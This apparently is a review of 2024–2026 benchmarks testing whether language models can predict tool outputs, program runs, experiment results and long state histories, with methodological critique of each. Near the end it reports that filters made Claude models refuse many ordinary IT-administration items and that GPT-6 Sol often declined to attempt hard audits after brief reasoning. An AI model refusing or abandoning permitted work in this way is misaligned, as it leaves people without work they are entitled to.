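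Two alternative rewards worked less well. In one, a judge decided whether the new prediction or the untrained model's prediction was closer to the real reply. This gave little information per answer, and the model learned slowly. In the other, a judge tried to pick out the real reply from two candidates. The model barely improved, because once a prediction was almost identical to the real reply, the judge's choice was arbitrary.

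### Checks by program

The Qwen Team also tested the models with programs that check whether each prediction is correct. A language model then removed wrong answers that the programs might have accepted. Unlike the ratings, these scores are percentages of correct predictions. The checks test whether the models can follow special instructions (for example, that an installation should fail), reproduce errors, and track changes over a long history.

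GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 72.93%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 70.72%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 67.57% and the large Qwen model at 67.12%. The paper's text ranks the large Qwen model second, but its table ranks it fourth. Training helped, since the ordinary Qwen3.5 model of that size scored 60.04%. However, the lead over GPT-5.4 disappears when programs do the marking.

The checks on long histories are the closest the benchmark comes to testing unreported effects. In these checks, the correct reply depends on something an earlier action changed, such as a file or a database entry. The table compares them with the checks on errors, in percent.

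| Model | Terminal: errors | Terminal: long history | SWE: errors | SWE: long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.0 | 56.1 | 59.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 77.7 | 51.2 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.7 | 42.7 | 56.7 | 31.7 |

In terminals, models were much better at predicting that a command would fail than at tracking what earlier commands had done, and none got more than 56.1% of the long-history cases right. Training raised the large model's score on long histories in SWE from 31.7% to 57.1%. This is better evidence that it learned to track state than the small rise in its overall rating. The checks aren't fully independent of the ratings, because the team kept only cases in which the program and the judge agreed.

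### How the model reasons

The Qwen Team examined the reasoning behind 129 predictions in the text domains. The model wrote "Wait!" 1,347 times, about ten times per prediction, usually to check or revise something. In Search, where its prompt contained the answer the agent was looking for, it deliberately left that answer out of its reply to an unrelated query. In one terminal session, it recognised that it could not compute the output of a random-number generator, even though the starting value was fixed, and produced numbers in the right format instead.

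These cases come from curated demonstrations, so they show what the model can do but not how often it does it. A count of interruptions also doesn't show how many corrected a mistake.

### Training agents inside the simulator

The Qwen Team also trained agents in environments simulated by the large model, then tested them in real ones. One experiment used 4,000 invented environments for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that handles jobs such as email and file management. Training in them raised a small Qwen agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. When the simulator was Qwen3.6-Plus, which scores about eight points lower on AgentWorldBench, the agent reached only 66.7 and 47.8. This suggests that a better simulator makes a better training environment, though the experiment compared only two simulators.

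For agents that call tools through MCP, simulation helped only with detailed instructions:

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The detailed instructions described the environment's hidden state, such as the contents of a database. They also specified when the simulator should return errors or incomplete results, so that the agent would practise dealing with them. The experiment doesn't show how much each part of the instructions contributed. The Qwen Team suggests that the simulator needed enough information about the state to reply faithfully, which fits the results on hidden workflows and simulated shops.

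The claim that training in simulation can beat training in a real environment is based on a comparison in web search. The team created 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. An agent can't answer questions about these facts from memory, so it has to search. The team then compared an agent trained only in these worlds with one trained on a live search engine. On WideSearch, a test in which agents fill in tables with information from the web, the F1 score rose from 34.0% before training to 50.3% with simulated search and 45.6% with real search.

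The simulator's search results were designed to contain clues to the answer but not the full answer, and the agent trained on them learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0. The agent trained on real search results went from 2.5 to 1.5, because those results often contained enough information. The first agent's advantage may therefore come from the more demanding design of its search results. Real search results could be made similarly demanding by shortening them.

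The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, so the agent trained on real searches might have caught up later. The two agents must also have trained on different questions, since a live search engine can't answer questions about invented facts. The result shows that simulated training can work well for search, but not that it is better in general.

### Prediction as preparation for acting

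In a last set of experiments, the Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train a small model on predicting the environment's replies alone, with no practice in using tools, and then tested it as an agent. Its success rate rose from 33.25% to 39.55% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 64.47% to 67.86% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

The team attributes the gains to better predictions during the agent's reasoning. When the agent explicitly predicted what an action would do, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server Postfix rejected the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the agent predicted that Postfix would route the message before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routing until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that Postfix checks the recipient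 first, added the address to the list of known recipients and completed the task.

But another kind of reinforcement learning might have helped as much. The experiment started from an internal model that had not gone through reinforcement learning on prediction, and the team did not train a second copy on something else for comparison. Prediction training raised the model's Claw-Eval score from 53.6 to 64.9, but the ordinary Qwen3.5 model of the same size scored 65.4 without that training.

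## The outcome of running a program or an experiment (MLE-World)

Running a script from the terminal can take much longer than listing a directory. A program that trains a machine-learning model may run for hours and then crash on its last line. An agent that predicted the crash could fix the line before running the program. Researchers tested language models on much shorter programs before attempting such predictions.

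*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input and the resulting output. The model either predicts the output from the function and input, or finds an input that makes the function produce a given output. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 81% of the outputs and 75% of the inputs right, while Meta's Code Llama 34B got 46% and 50%. Many models that scored high on writing code did not do correspondingly well on these tasks.

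### Variable values after every line

A model can also learn from records of what programs do while they run. Here is an invented four-line function:

```python
def restock(stock):
    returned = 1
    stock = stock + returned
    return "kettles: " + str(stock)
```

If someone calls it with a stock of 8, a tracing tool can record the function's variables after each line:

| Line | Variables afterwards |
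|---|---|
| `def restock(stock)` | stock = 8 |
| `returned = 1` | stock unchanged, returned = 1 |
| `stock = stock + returned` | stock = 9, returned unchanged |
| `return "kettles: " + str(stock)` | the function returns "kettles: 9" |

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) trained Code World Model, a model with 32 billion parameters, on traces like this from more than 120 million functions. Given the code, the model continues the trace by alternately predicting the variables and the next line to run. In `restock`, the next line is always the one below, but in a loop the model has to predict from the current values whether the loop repeats.

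These traces leave out global variables and any effects the program has outside itself. If `restock` also wrote the new count to a database, the trace would look the same.

In a trial with smaller models, adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of real bugs fixed on SWE-Bench Verified barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding recorded sessions in which agents edited code and ran commands raised that share to 22.1%. Better prediction may not be the reason, because the model also learns from those sessions how an agent acts. The finished Code World Model scored 94.3% on CRUXEval outputs.

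### Where the traces go wrong

In *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026), Code World Model wrote out full traces for the same functions and got 85.0% of the outputs right. Strings made up 46% of all outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani attributes the string errors to how language models divide text into tokens. For example, "-." is one token on its own, but that token doesn't occur in the tokenized string "a-.-.b", so the model can fail to find the separator when it has to split the string at "-.".

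To test this explanation, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. The model handled the chosen string functions correctly 95.3% of the time when each appeared alone. If errors were independent, it would get five nested functions right $0.953^5$, or 79%, of the time, but it got them right 25% of the time. It made no mistakes in 70 equally deep programs that used numbers, lists and other types of data.

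Long runs failed for a different reason. In a test where every line rearranged the values of five variables, accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. Most of the errors came from writing down the wrong line of the program, which made all the later values wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct next line at each step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 lines.

### Longer programs in 2026

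*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to problems from difficult programming contests. In each of 400 cases, the models had to predict, without executing any code, the program's output on an input that leads to a short run and on one that leads to a longer run. They also had to predict the values of selected variables at two points in the longer run, partway through a loop and just after it. In one case, the input is a string of zeros and ones, with 5 characters for the short run and 1,002 for the longer one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

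| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
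| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Models predict outcomes much more accurately with reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested models on tool code without reasoning, so the scores they report probably understate what the same models can do.

With the longer input, 339 of the high-reasoning models' correct Python answers became wrong, and only 26 wrong answers became correct. Length may not be the only cause, since a different input can also make the program take other branches and produce larger numbers. The scores for variables are lower partly because a model has to get several values right at once, in a set format.

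On one library routine, which finds the minimum-cost flow through a network, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the others answered none. One routine is weak evidence about library code in general, but the result shows that a model can do well on contest programs and still fail on almost every question about a particular piece of ordinary software.

### What MLE-World sees and predicts

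In these tests, running the program would usually have been quicker than asking a model. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where prediction can save hours. An agent called AIDE enters machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle by writing programs that train models. It drafts a program, runs it, then debugs or improves it, so every attempt requires one real run.

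MLE-World is a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that predicts the result of such a run. It receives the program, the installed packages with their versions, the time limit and an overview of the data, including file names, table sizes and example values. It then writes four fields in this order:

- the exception type, meaning the kind of error that stops the program, or "none"
- the terminal output, including the training log and any error message
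- the validation score, which the program computes on data it held back from training
- whether the program writes a file that the agent can submit

Ko and colleagues trained the model on 497,056 programs that agents had written for 17 competitions. More than half of the programs had crashed, and another 7% had run out of time.

Its confidence score comes from the first field. Each of the 82 exception types, counting "none", is a single token, so the model assigns a probability to every type before it writes anything else. For an input $x$, the confidence is the highest of these probabilities:

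$$p_{\max}(x) = \max_{c}\, p(c \mid x)$$

If the model gives 70% to "none", 20% to a ValueError and 10% to everything else, its confidence is 0.7. In tests, all the fields were more accurate when this confidence was higher, even though it doesn't directly measure anything about the validation score.

### Accuracy against simpler guesses

The test set contained 1,700 new programs for the same 17 competitions. For failed runs, a language model judged whether the predicted terminal output would lead an agent to the same repair as the real output. For successful runs, it judged whether the predicted main result was within 15% of the real one. The judge agreed with human labels in 96.7% of 120 cases. A predicted validation score counted as correct if it was within 5% of the real score. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

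| Predictor | Terminal output | Exception type | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9 | 86.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 41.1 | 57.2 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 17.8 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| Copy the result of the most similar past program | 28.0 | 41.1 | 55.6 |
| Give the typical result for the competition | – | 34.2 | 55.2 |

The methods in the last two rows use no model, yet they predict validation scores far better than both prompted models. Much of MLE-World's success on validation scores therefore probably comes from having learned which scores are normal in each competition. Its predictions of terminal output are better evidence that it has learned how programs fail, because a one-line difference in the code can cause a different error, and copying the output of a similar program rarely predicts that error correctly.

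MLE-World recognized every syntax error, and a careful reader can see such errors in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, predicting the right terminal output for only 46.1% of them. Running time depends on the machine as well as the program, and the input doesn't describe the machine.

On three competitions that were not in its training data, MLE-World's accuracy on terminal output fell to 53.3%, while DeepSeek's was 42.1%. DeepSeek scored slightly higher on exception types, 63.7% to 60.3%. MLE-World would therefore lose much of its advantage on a new competition.

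### What the agent gains

Ko and colleagues had the agent consider four candidate programs at each step and run at most one. They tried five ways of using the predictions. In a second version, the agent could also skip the run and continue with the predicted output if MLE-World's confidence was high enough. The score is the average percentage of human leaderboard entries that the agent's final submission beats. Each trial lasted up to 12 hours.

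| Use of the predictions | Score, no skipping | Score, skipping | Hours of real runs, no skipping | Hours of real runs, skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AIDE alone) | 45.4 | – | 9.94 | – |
| Revise the program after each prediction | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.29 | 5.68 |
| Have a model compare candidates in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.84 | 5.14 |
| Combine the candidates into a new program | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.93 | 4.77 |
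| Take the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.87 | 5.98 |
| Take the best predicted score, with a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.90 | 6.22 |

Skipping saved 30–40% of the running time without an obvious loss of quality. The gains in score are less certain, because the reported improvement of up to 22.1% is a rise from 45.4 to 55.4, and AIDE's average has a standard error of 4.8 points.

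The agent saved this time mostly by skipping long runs that it expected to succeed. On the test programs, the confidence threshold for these runs was low enough to skip 99.6% of their running time. The agent still ran many programs that it expected to crash, because a crash usually happens within seconds and returns the exact error message. A separate rule required the agent to actually run any program with a new best predicted score before submitting it, so it could not rely on predictions alone.

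Programs that were expected to time out were never run. In earlier eight-hour trials, fewer than 3% of AIDE's runs timed out, but those runs took up half of its running time. Timeouts are therefore the most valuable failures to predict, but MLE-World predicts them less well than any other kind of failure.

Predicted failures also helped the agent choose between candidate programs. When Ko and colleagues picked one of four programs at random, it produced a valid submission 26.1% of the time. The rate rose to 41.9% when they picked among those that MLE-World predicted would work. Ranking those programs by predicted score added almost nothing.

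MLE-World was built on half a million past runs from the same competitions, and AIDE on its own had no access to them. An agent that could search those records might have closed part of the gap, but Ko and colleagues did not test one.

### The gain from a proposed change

MLE-World predicts what a complete program will print. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, ask for a single number, the improvement that a change to an AI system will bring. The change might be a new learning-rate schedule or a different training objective. In their notation, an experiment with change $a$ in research environment $E$ ends in a state $s$, and $g(s)$ is its gain over an unchanged reference system. Since $s$ can vary from run to run, the model predicts the median:

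$$\hat{g} \approx \text{Median}_{s \sim E(\cdot \mid a)}\,[g(s)]$$

The predictor is Claude Opus 5 without extra training. It reads a description of the environment and the proposed change, and in some conditions it also reads records of past experiments. The nine environments cover training and running language models, and their 2,653 experiments took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

Wang and colleagues measured how well the predictions ordered the changes, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

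| Environment | No records | Records from the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Distillation for mathematics | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speed of a finished model | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The records also help a much simpler method, which takes the median gain of the most similar past experiments. Its ranking was better than that of Opus 5 without records in four of the five environments, but worse than that of Opus 5 with records.

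Records from other set-ups helped less. Across five set-ups that train small language models, using 244 records from the other four to predict each one raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. But the average error in the size of the gain fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0122 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The five set-ups are fairly similar, so it's unknown whether records of training runs would help predict, say, the speed of a finished model.

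Records from another set-up can also mislead. One of the five set-ups, Nanochat, already used an optimizer called Muon, and a proposed variant of Muon made its result worse by 0.036. The simple method predicted an improvement of 0.018, because similar changes had helped in set-ups with different starting points. Opus 5 without records predicted that the result would get worse by 0.035.

To test whether better predictions lead to better choices, Wang and colleagues had the model pick three of 16 changes to try. They measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of all 16. Records from the same environment reduced this shortfall by 58% on average, and records from other environments by 52%. Predictions for all 16 changes cost about $6, while one typical experiment costs about $127.

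### More reasoning or more records

On short programs, reasoning raised accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points. On the proposed changes to OLMo3-100M, increasing Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting raised the rank correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. With the lowest setting, adding records raised it to 0.89. A short program's text and input determine its output, so a model can usually work it out by reasoning longer. The result of a training run also depends on how the data and the training method interact, which nobody can fully derive from a description.

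Some programs in Ko and colleagues' data finished in one run and timed out in another, so the outcome depends partly on chance. If a program times out in three runs out of ten, the right prediction is a 30% probability of a timeout. A predictor is calibrated if the events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. MLE-World's training encourages calibration for exception types by penalizing the model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the real outcome. Over many runs, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. But Ko and colleagues report only that accuracy rises with confidence, which does not establish that the model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7.

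Chance also limits how accurate a predicted gain can be. Wang and colleagues repeated the unchanged mathematics training 21 times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.586 percentage points. If the scores of changed systems vary as much and follow a bell curve, even a perfect prediction of the median would be off by an average of about 0.47 points (0.8 standard deviations). Opus 5 with records was off by 0.91 points.

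A median also leaves out how widely the results may vary. Suppose one change improves a score by 0.4 to 0.6 points, while another could lower it by as much as 4 or raise it by as much as 5, and both have a median gain of 0.5. An agent that can run several experiments and keep the best result should try the second, but it couldn't tell the two apart from their predicted medians.

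## Dependent objects and long histories (GlobeBench)

GlobeBench, which Saban and colleagues released in October 2026, tests predictions for which the prompt contains everything needed to work out the answer. By contrast, nobody can fully derive the result of a training run from its description. Each of GlobeBench's 1,632 items gives a model the earlier actions and the environment's replies, followed by one final action, and the model has to write the reply to that action. As on AgentWorldBench, the earlier replies are always the real ones, so a model's mistakes can't carry over to later steps.

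The items come from five domains: code (526 items), business software (381), games (334), mathematics and science (198), and customer-service dialogue (193). Each item tests one of 19 skills. For example, a model may have to keep track of a written value until something overwrites it, or refuse an action the user has no permission for.

A procedure generates each item by fixing the order of its steps, such as writing a file, revoking a permission and then trying to read the file. It can also lengthen the history with filler actions that don't affect the tested state. A program then executes the final action to get the reference outcome. For 955 items, that program is a small simulator whose rules the researchers wrote. An automatic check requires the history to contain everything the answer depends on, so missing rules should not explain failures here, although they could in the ServiceNow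 tests.

### Impact radius and reach-back

Saban and colleagues use two measures to describe an item's difficulty. One is impact radius, which is how far the effects of the final action spread. The table shows its four levels and the average success of the 20 models they tested.

| Level | What the final action changes | Items | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | nothing | 552 | 43.49% |
| L1 | one object that it names | 33 | 27.12% |
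| L2 | two or more objects, all of which it names | 59 | 27.54% |
| L3 | at least one object that it does not name | 977 | 5.10% |

Looking up an order would be L0. Cancelling the kettle order would be L3, because it also changes the stock count.

Reach-back is the number of turns since the event that determines the outcome. In one game, the player tries to craft a charge for a banana, but a quota set eleven turns earlier is already used up. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the crafting would succeed, but the game's actual message was that the banana was full and the quota exceeded. The prediction is plausible based on the last action alone. Thirteen of the 20 models got this item right. The item counts as L0 because a refused action changes nothing.

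Average success was 42.3% on items that required looking back up to 40 turns and 11.4% on items that required looking back further. Taken at face value, the two measures suggest that models can't predict side effects and that they lose track of distant events.

### Twenty models

Saban and colleagues tested 18 general-purpose models, each at a high reasoning setting, and two models trained as simulators. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first by a wide margin. The table shows the success rates of ten models, in percent.

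| Model | All items | L0 | L3 | Up to 40 turns | Beyond 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.57 | 76.45 | 34.29 | 73.53 | 40.52 |
| Grok 4.6 | 28.13 | 63.41 | 6.14 | 61.27 | 15.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.35 | 53.99 | 8.39 | 53.92 | 16.36 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 25.31 | 57.61 | 5.63 | 55.64 | 14.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.18 | 57.61 | 5.94 | 55.39 | 14.35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.00 | 55.25 | 6.04 | 54.90 | 13.67 |
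| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.75 | 46.01 | 5.22 | 46.81 | 11.74 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 14.46 | 34.78 | 1.43 | 33.09 | 7.21 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.97 | 29.89 | 2.87 | 29.90 | 8.14 |
| Digital World Model | 5.21 | 13.04 | 0.51 | 12.25 | 2.77 |

Astra leads Grok 4.6 by 21 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 24. The interval accounts for the choice of items but not for variation between repeated answers, because each model answered each item only once. The order below Astra is less certain. Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.5 solved 413 and 411 items, and each solved more than 120 that the other missed.

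No model solved 631 of the 1,632 items. Each of the other 1,001 was solved by at least one model, and 199 of those only by Astra. An unsolved item may be very hard, or its reference answer may be faulty. Six annotators with computer science degrees checked 200 reference answers and gave nearly all of them top marks. This is little evidence about the unsolved items, because 553 of those are L3, while only six of the 78 released items that all six annotators rated are L3.

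A language model then checked almost the whole benchmark and gave 392 reference answers a low mark on at least one criterion, usually for contradicting the history. Saban and colleagues replayed two of the disputed items in a real database, and the reference answer was right both times. They treat the 392 as needing manual review, so some of the unsolved items may still be faulty.

### A vote that depends on a hidden number

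Most of the hard items are what Saban and colleagues call synthetic long-horizon audits. After a long generated history, the final action is a request for a detailed report on the resulting state. The task in which Grok 4.6 computed 262 instead of 89 is one of these.

In this audit, a business system has to decide on 24 requests to change the status of a resource, for instance from active to suspended. Each request names sponsors, whose votes have different weights. The system allows the request if the votes reach a threshold and the resource currently has the status that the request expects. Both the weights and the status depend on a hidden number $c$, the resource's "capability":

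$$\text{weight of sponsor } p = 1 + \big((c + 17p + 13r) \bmod 5\big), \qquad \text{status} = (c + v) \bmod 4$$

Here "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5, $r$ is the resource's number (33) and $v$ is its version (60). A status of 0 means provisioned, 1 active, 2 suspended and 3 retired.

The first action in the history contains these rules. Action 34 sets the capability to 819, and later operations change it 48 more times through a network in which resources inherit from one another. The replies show only whether the system applied or ignored each operation, so all of these changes are unreported effects. The last action before the audit changes the capability to 89.

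The first request names sponsors 11, 2 and 16, needs five votes and expects the resource to be active. Putting each model's capability into the formulas gives:

| | Astra, c = 89 (correct) | Grok 4.6, c = 262 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the three sponsors | 1, 3, 1 | 4, 1, 4 |
| Total | 5 | 9 |
| Status | active | suspended |
| Decision | allowed | denied |

Grok's wrong denial also cancelled the rest of the first batch. Over the whole audit, Grok predicted none of the 12 status changes that the real system made.

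GPT-6 Astra passed 56 of the 76 audits of this kind. GPT-5.5 passed three, Grok 4.6 passed one and the other 17 models passed none. Astra gave the correct capability for 84% of the requests and Grok for 4%. Grok's main weakness was in tracking the state, since it usually applied the rules correctly to the capability it gave. The status it reported followed from that capability in 92% of cases, and the weights did in 75%.

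Models also sometimes misapplied the rules when they had the state right. In such cases, on these audits and a related type, Grok and three other strong models decided 61% to 91% of requests correctly, compared with over 99% for Astra.

When Grok gave the wrong capability, its answer matched an earlier true value of the same resource 31% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guesses. This suggests that Grok often missed later updates, although 262 never appears in the example resource's history. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) found a similar pattern in Jev, a model that chooses between given options in a single pass. Jev could find any single record in logs of up to 20,000 tokens, but its accuracy was only 53% to 80% when the answer depended on 16 updates to a user's record. Of its 145 wrong answers in the update tests, 134 were earlier states of the same user.

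On L3 items with a reach-back beyond 40 turns, Astra's median answer took about 8,300 tokens and Grok's took about 39,900, so Astra did not succeed by reasoning for longer. The two companies count tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

### What the 5.10% measures

Saban and colleagues' appendix gives good reasons to doubt the conclusion in their summary that accuracy falls as actions affect more of the environment. As evidence for that conclusion, they cite the 5.10% success rate for changes that must reach dependent objects.

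GlobeBench measures the impact radius of some items by comparing the state before and after the final action. For others, the procedure that generated the item assigned a level. Of the 977 L3 items, 953 have an assigned level, and 945 of these are long audits. An audit is labeled L3 because its answer depends on many parts of the state, but that doesn't show that the final action changes objects it doesn't name. The L3 label is therefore a better indication of how much the model has to know than of how far a change spreads.

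Success looks quite different on the items with a measured level:

| Level | Success, measured level | Success, assigned level | Items, measured level | Items, assigned level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 43.5% | – | 552 | 0 |
| L1 | 49.2% | 0.7% | 18 | 15 |
| L2 | 36.9% | 0.0% | 44 | 15 |
| L3 | 51.9% | 3.9% | 24 | 953 |

Models did better on the 24 items with measured side effects than on items where nothing changed, which shows that the low average comes from the audits. 24 items are too few to show that side effects are easy to predict.

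Only 32 items test side-effect propagation separately. In these items, the final action reads part of the state to check whether an earlier action's effects reached it. Models solved 38.28% of them on average, nearly twice their average over the whole benchmark, and Astra solved 26. These items are better evidence than the L3 average of whether models can predict side effects, but 32 items are too few to compare models closely.

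A model can also make the opposite mistake and predict effects that are too large. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested this with 11 models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, expand and fight. They saved a game, changed one thing, such as a civilization's treasury, and let the changed and unchanged versions run on. The models had to forecast both. The score compares the predicted effects $\hat{d}$ with the real ones $d$:

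$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum |\hat{d} - d|}{\sum |d|}$$

A model that predicts no effect scores 0. If the real effect is 10 and the model predicts 25, the score is −0.5. In the main setting, nine of the 11 models scored below −0.3, even though most predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. They also changed their forecasts as much for placebo edits, which should have had little or no effect, as for real edits.

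### Comparing items from the same procedure

The drop beyond 40 turns has a similar weakness. Suppose one procedure generates 90 short items and 10 long ones, and models solve half of each. Another generates 100 long items of a much harder kind, and models solve 5% of them. Success is then 50% on short items and 9% on long ones, although length made no difference within the first procedure. (The numbers are invented.)

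To check for this, Saban and colleagues compared long and short items within groups of similar items and averaged the differences:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_g w_g \,(p_g^{\text{long}} - p_g^{\text{short}})}{\sum_g w_g}, \qquad w_g = \frac{n_g^{\text{short}} \, n_g^{\text{long}}}{n_g^{\text{short}} + n_g^{\text{long}}}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate in group $g$ and $n$ is the number of items. A group gets weight only if it has both short and long items, so the second procedure in the example would be excluded and the difference would be zero.

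| Items compared | Long minus short, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All items together | −30.84 | −33.53 to −28.13 |
| Within the same skill | −25.11 | −27.76 to −22.52 |
| Within the same procedure | +1.76 | −1.57 to 5.17 |

The gap remains within the same skill because a skill's short items are often simple questions and its long ones are audits. The gap disappears among items from the same procedure, but only 21 of the 62 procedures could be used for this comparison, and nearly all the long items compared have a reach-back of no more than 301 turns. The audits with a reach-back of 720 to 1,680 turns have no short versions, so the data can't show whether their length or their content makes them hard.

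The definition of reach-back adds to the problem. For simple questions, Saban and colleagues count from the last event that supports the answer, but for audits they count from the earliest event that the answer depends on. The voting audit's reach-back of 720 turns is therefore the distance to the action that states the rules. The resource's capability last changed immediately before the audit, so the reach-back would be close to zero if they counted it as they do for simple questions.

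Astra's results are also evidence against distance as the main cause. It solved 11% of items with a reach-back of 401 to 600 turns but 57% of those with a reach-back of 1,001 to 1,200. Most items in the first range come from four procedures on which Astra did not succeed at any distance.

Differences between domains also come largely from the share of L3 items. Average success was 27.8% in games and 25.5% in business software, but only about 12% in dialogue and in mathematics and science, where around 85% of the items are L3. On L3 items alone, models scored between 4% and 7% in every domain. The low score in mathematics and science is therefore weak evidence that models predict calculations worse than they predict games.

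### Overwriting a value or building on it

A better test of length would vary the number of updates while keeping their type the same. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) does this with StateBench, a set of abstract tasks with up to 64,000 state changes.

The type of update determines how much of the history a model can ignore. If a shop's log has the entries "set stock to 8" and later "set stock to 5", only the last entry matters. If the entries are "add 3" and "remove 1", the model needs all of them, and missing a single one makes the result wrong. Swapping values between variables is harder still, because the model must also track which value belongs to which variable.

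Frontier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well when values stayed fixed or new values replaced old ones. When each new value depended on earlier ones, accuracy fell sharply as the sequence grew, to near zero on the hardest tasks. Length therefore matters mainly when updates build on one another, which would explain why long histories did not lower success on GlobeBench's L0 items (42.6% within 40 turns and 45.8% beyond), while most models failed the voting audits.

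### One wrong balance

GlobeBench gives no partial credit, so long reports are harder to get right than short replies. In one audit of account balances, GPT-5.5 reported a balance of −95 instead of −94, which also put the total off by one. The answer counted as a failure even though the other 88 fields were correct.

In the 51 audits of this type, Grok 4.6, Qwen 3.8 Max, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got between 74% and 93% of the balances right. Astra passed all 51 and Grok passed 29. With partial credit, the gap between the models would be much smaller.

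Strict scoring doesn't explain the results on the voting audits, however. With partial credit for each capability, Astra would still score 84% and Grok 4%. Astra's errors were also concentrated in a few audits. If it had an independent 84% chance of getting each of the 12 resources right in an audit like the example, it would get all 12 right only about 12% of the time, but it passed 74% of these audits. In each audit, it seems to have either followed the whole history correctly or gotten much of it wrong.

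Across the benchmark, 53% of the wrong answers contained at least one incorrect value, and another 23% had only missing or extra fields. The rest, such as game outcomes described in prose, had no state fields to compare. Many of the wrong values look harmless. After a partly successful database update, GPT-5.6 Sol returned the right products in the right format, but gave a stock of 5 instead of 6. An agent training in such a simulation could not notice the mistake.

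### Answers that never came

Four Claude models refused many of the items, and Saban and colleagues counted every refusal as a failure. Nearly all the refusals came from Anthropic's filters against harmful cyber content, which can also block ordinary IT administration.

| Model | Items refused | Success on all items | Success on items not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 | 26.35% | 44.93% |
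| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 | 21.63% | 36.62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,044 | 15.93% | 44.22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 | 7.29% | 36.84% |

Counting refusals as failures makes sense for choosing a simulator, since an agent can't continue without a reply, but it doesn't measure how well the models predict. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 430 (45%) of the 957 items it did not refuse, which is close to Astra's score on all items.

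The two scores still aren't comparable, because the refused items are not a random sample. Opus 5.5 refused 56% of the code items but only 16% of the games. Since two thirds of the code items are L3, compared with 44% of the games, the items it answered were probably somewhat easier than average. Its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 26%, if it failed every refused item, to 68%, if it solved them all. A fair comparison would score every model on the same 957 items, which anyone can do because Saban and colleagues have published all the answers.

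GPT-6 Sol's score has a related problem, because the model often declined to attempt an answer. It did so 285 times on 357 of the hardest audits, typically after about 1,300 tokens of reasoning, while Astra typically used about 28,700 tokens on these audits. GPT-6 Sol once wrote that it could not "reliably compute the exact counterfactual audit". Its low score shows that it rarely completed this work under the test's settings, but not whether it would have failed if it had kept going.

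### The two trained simulators

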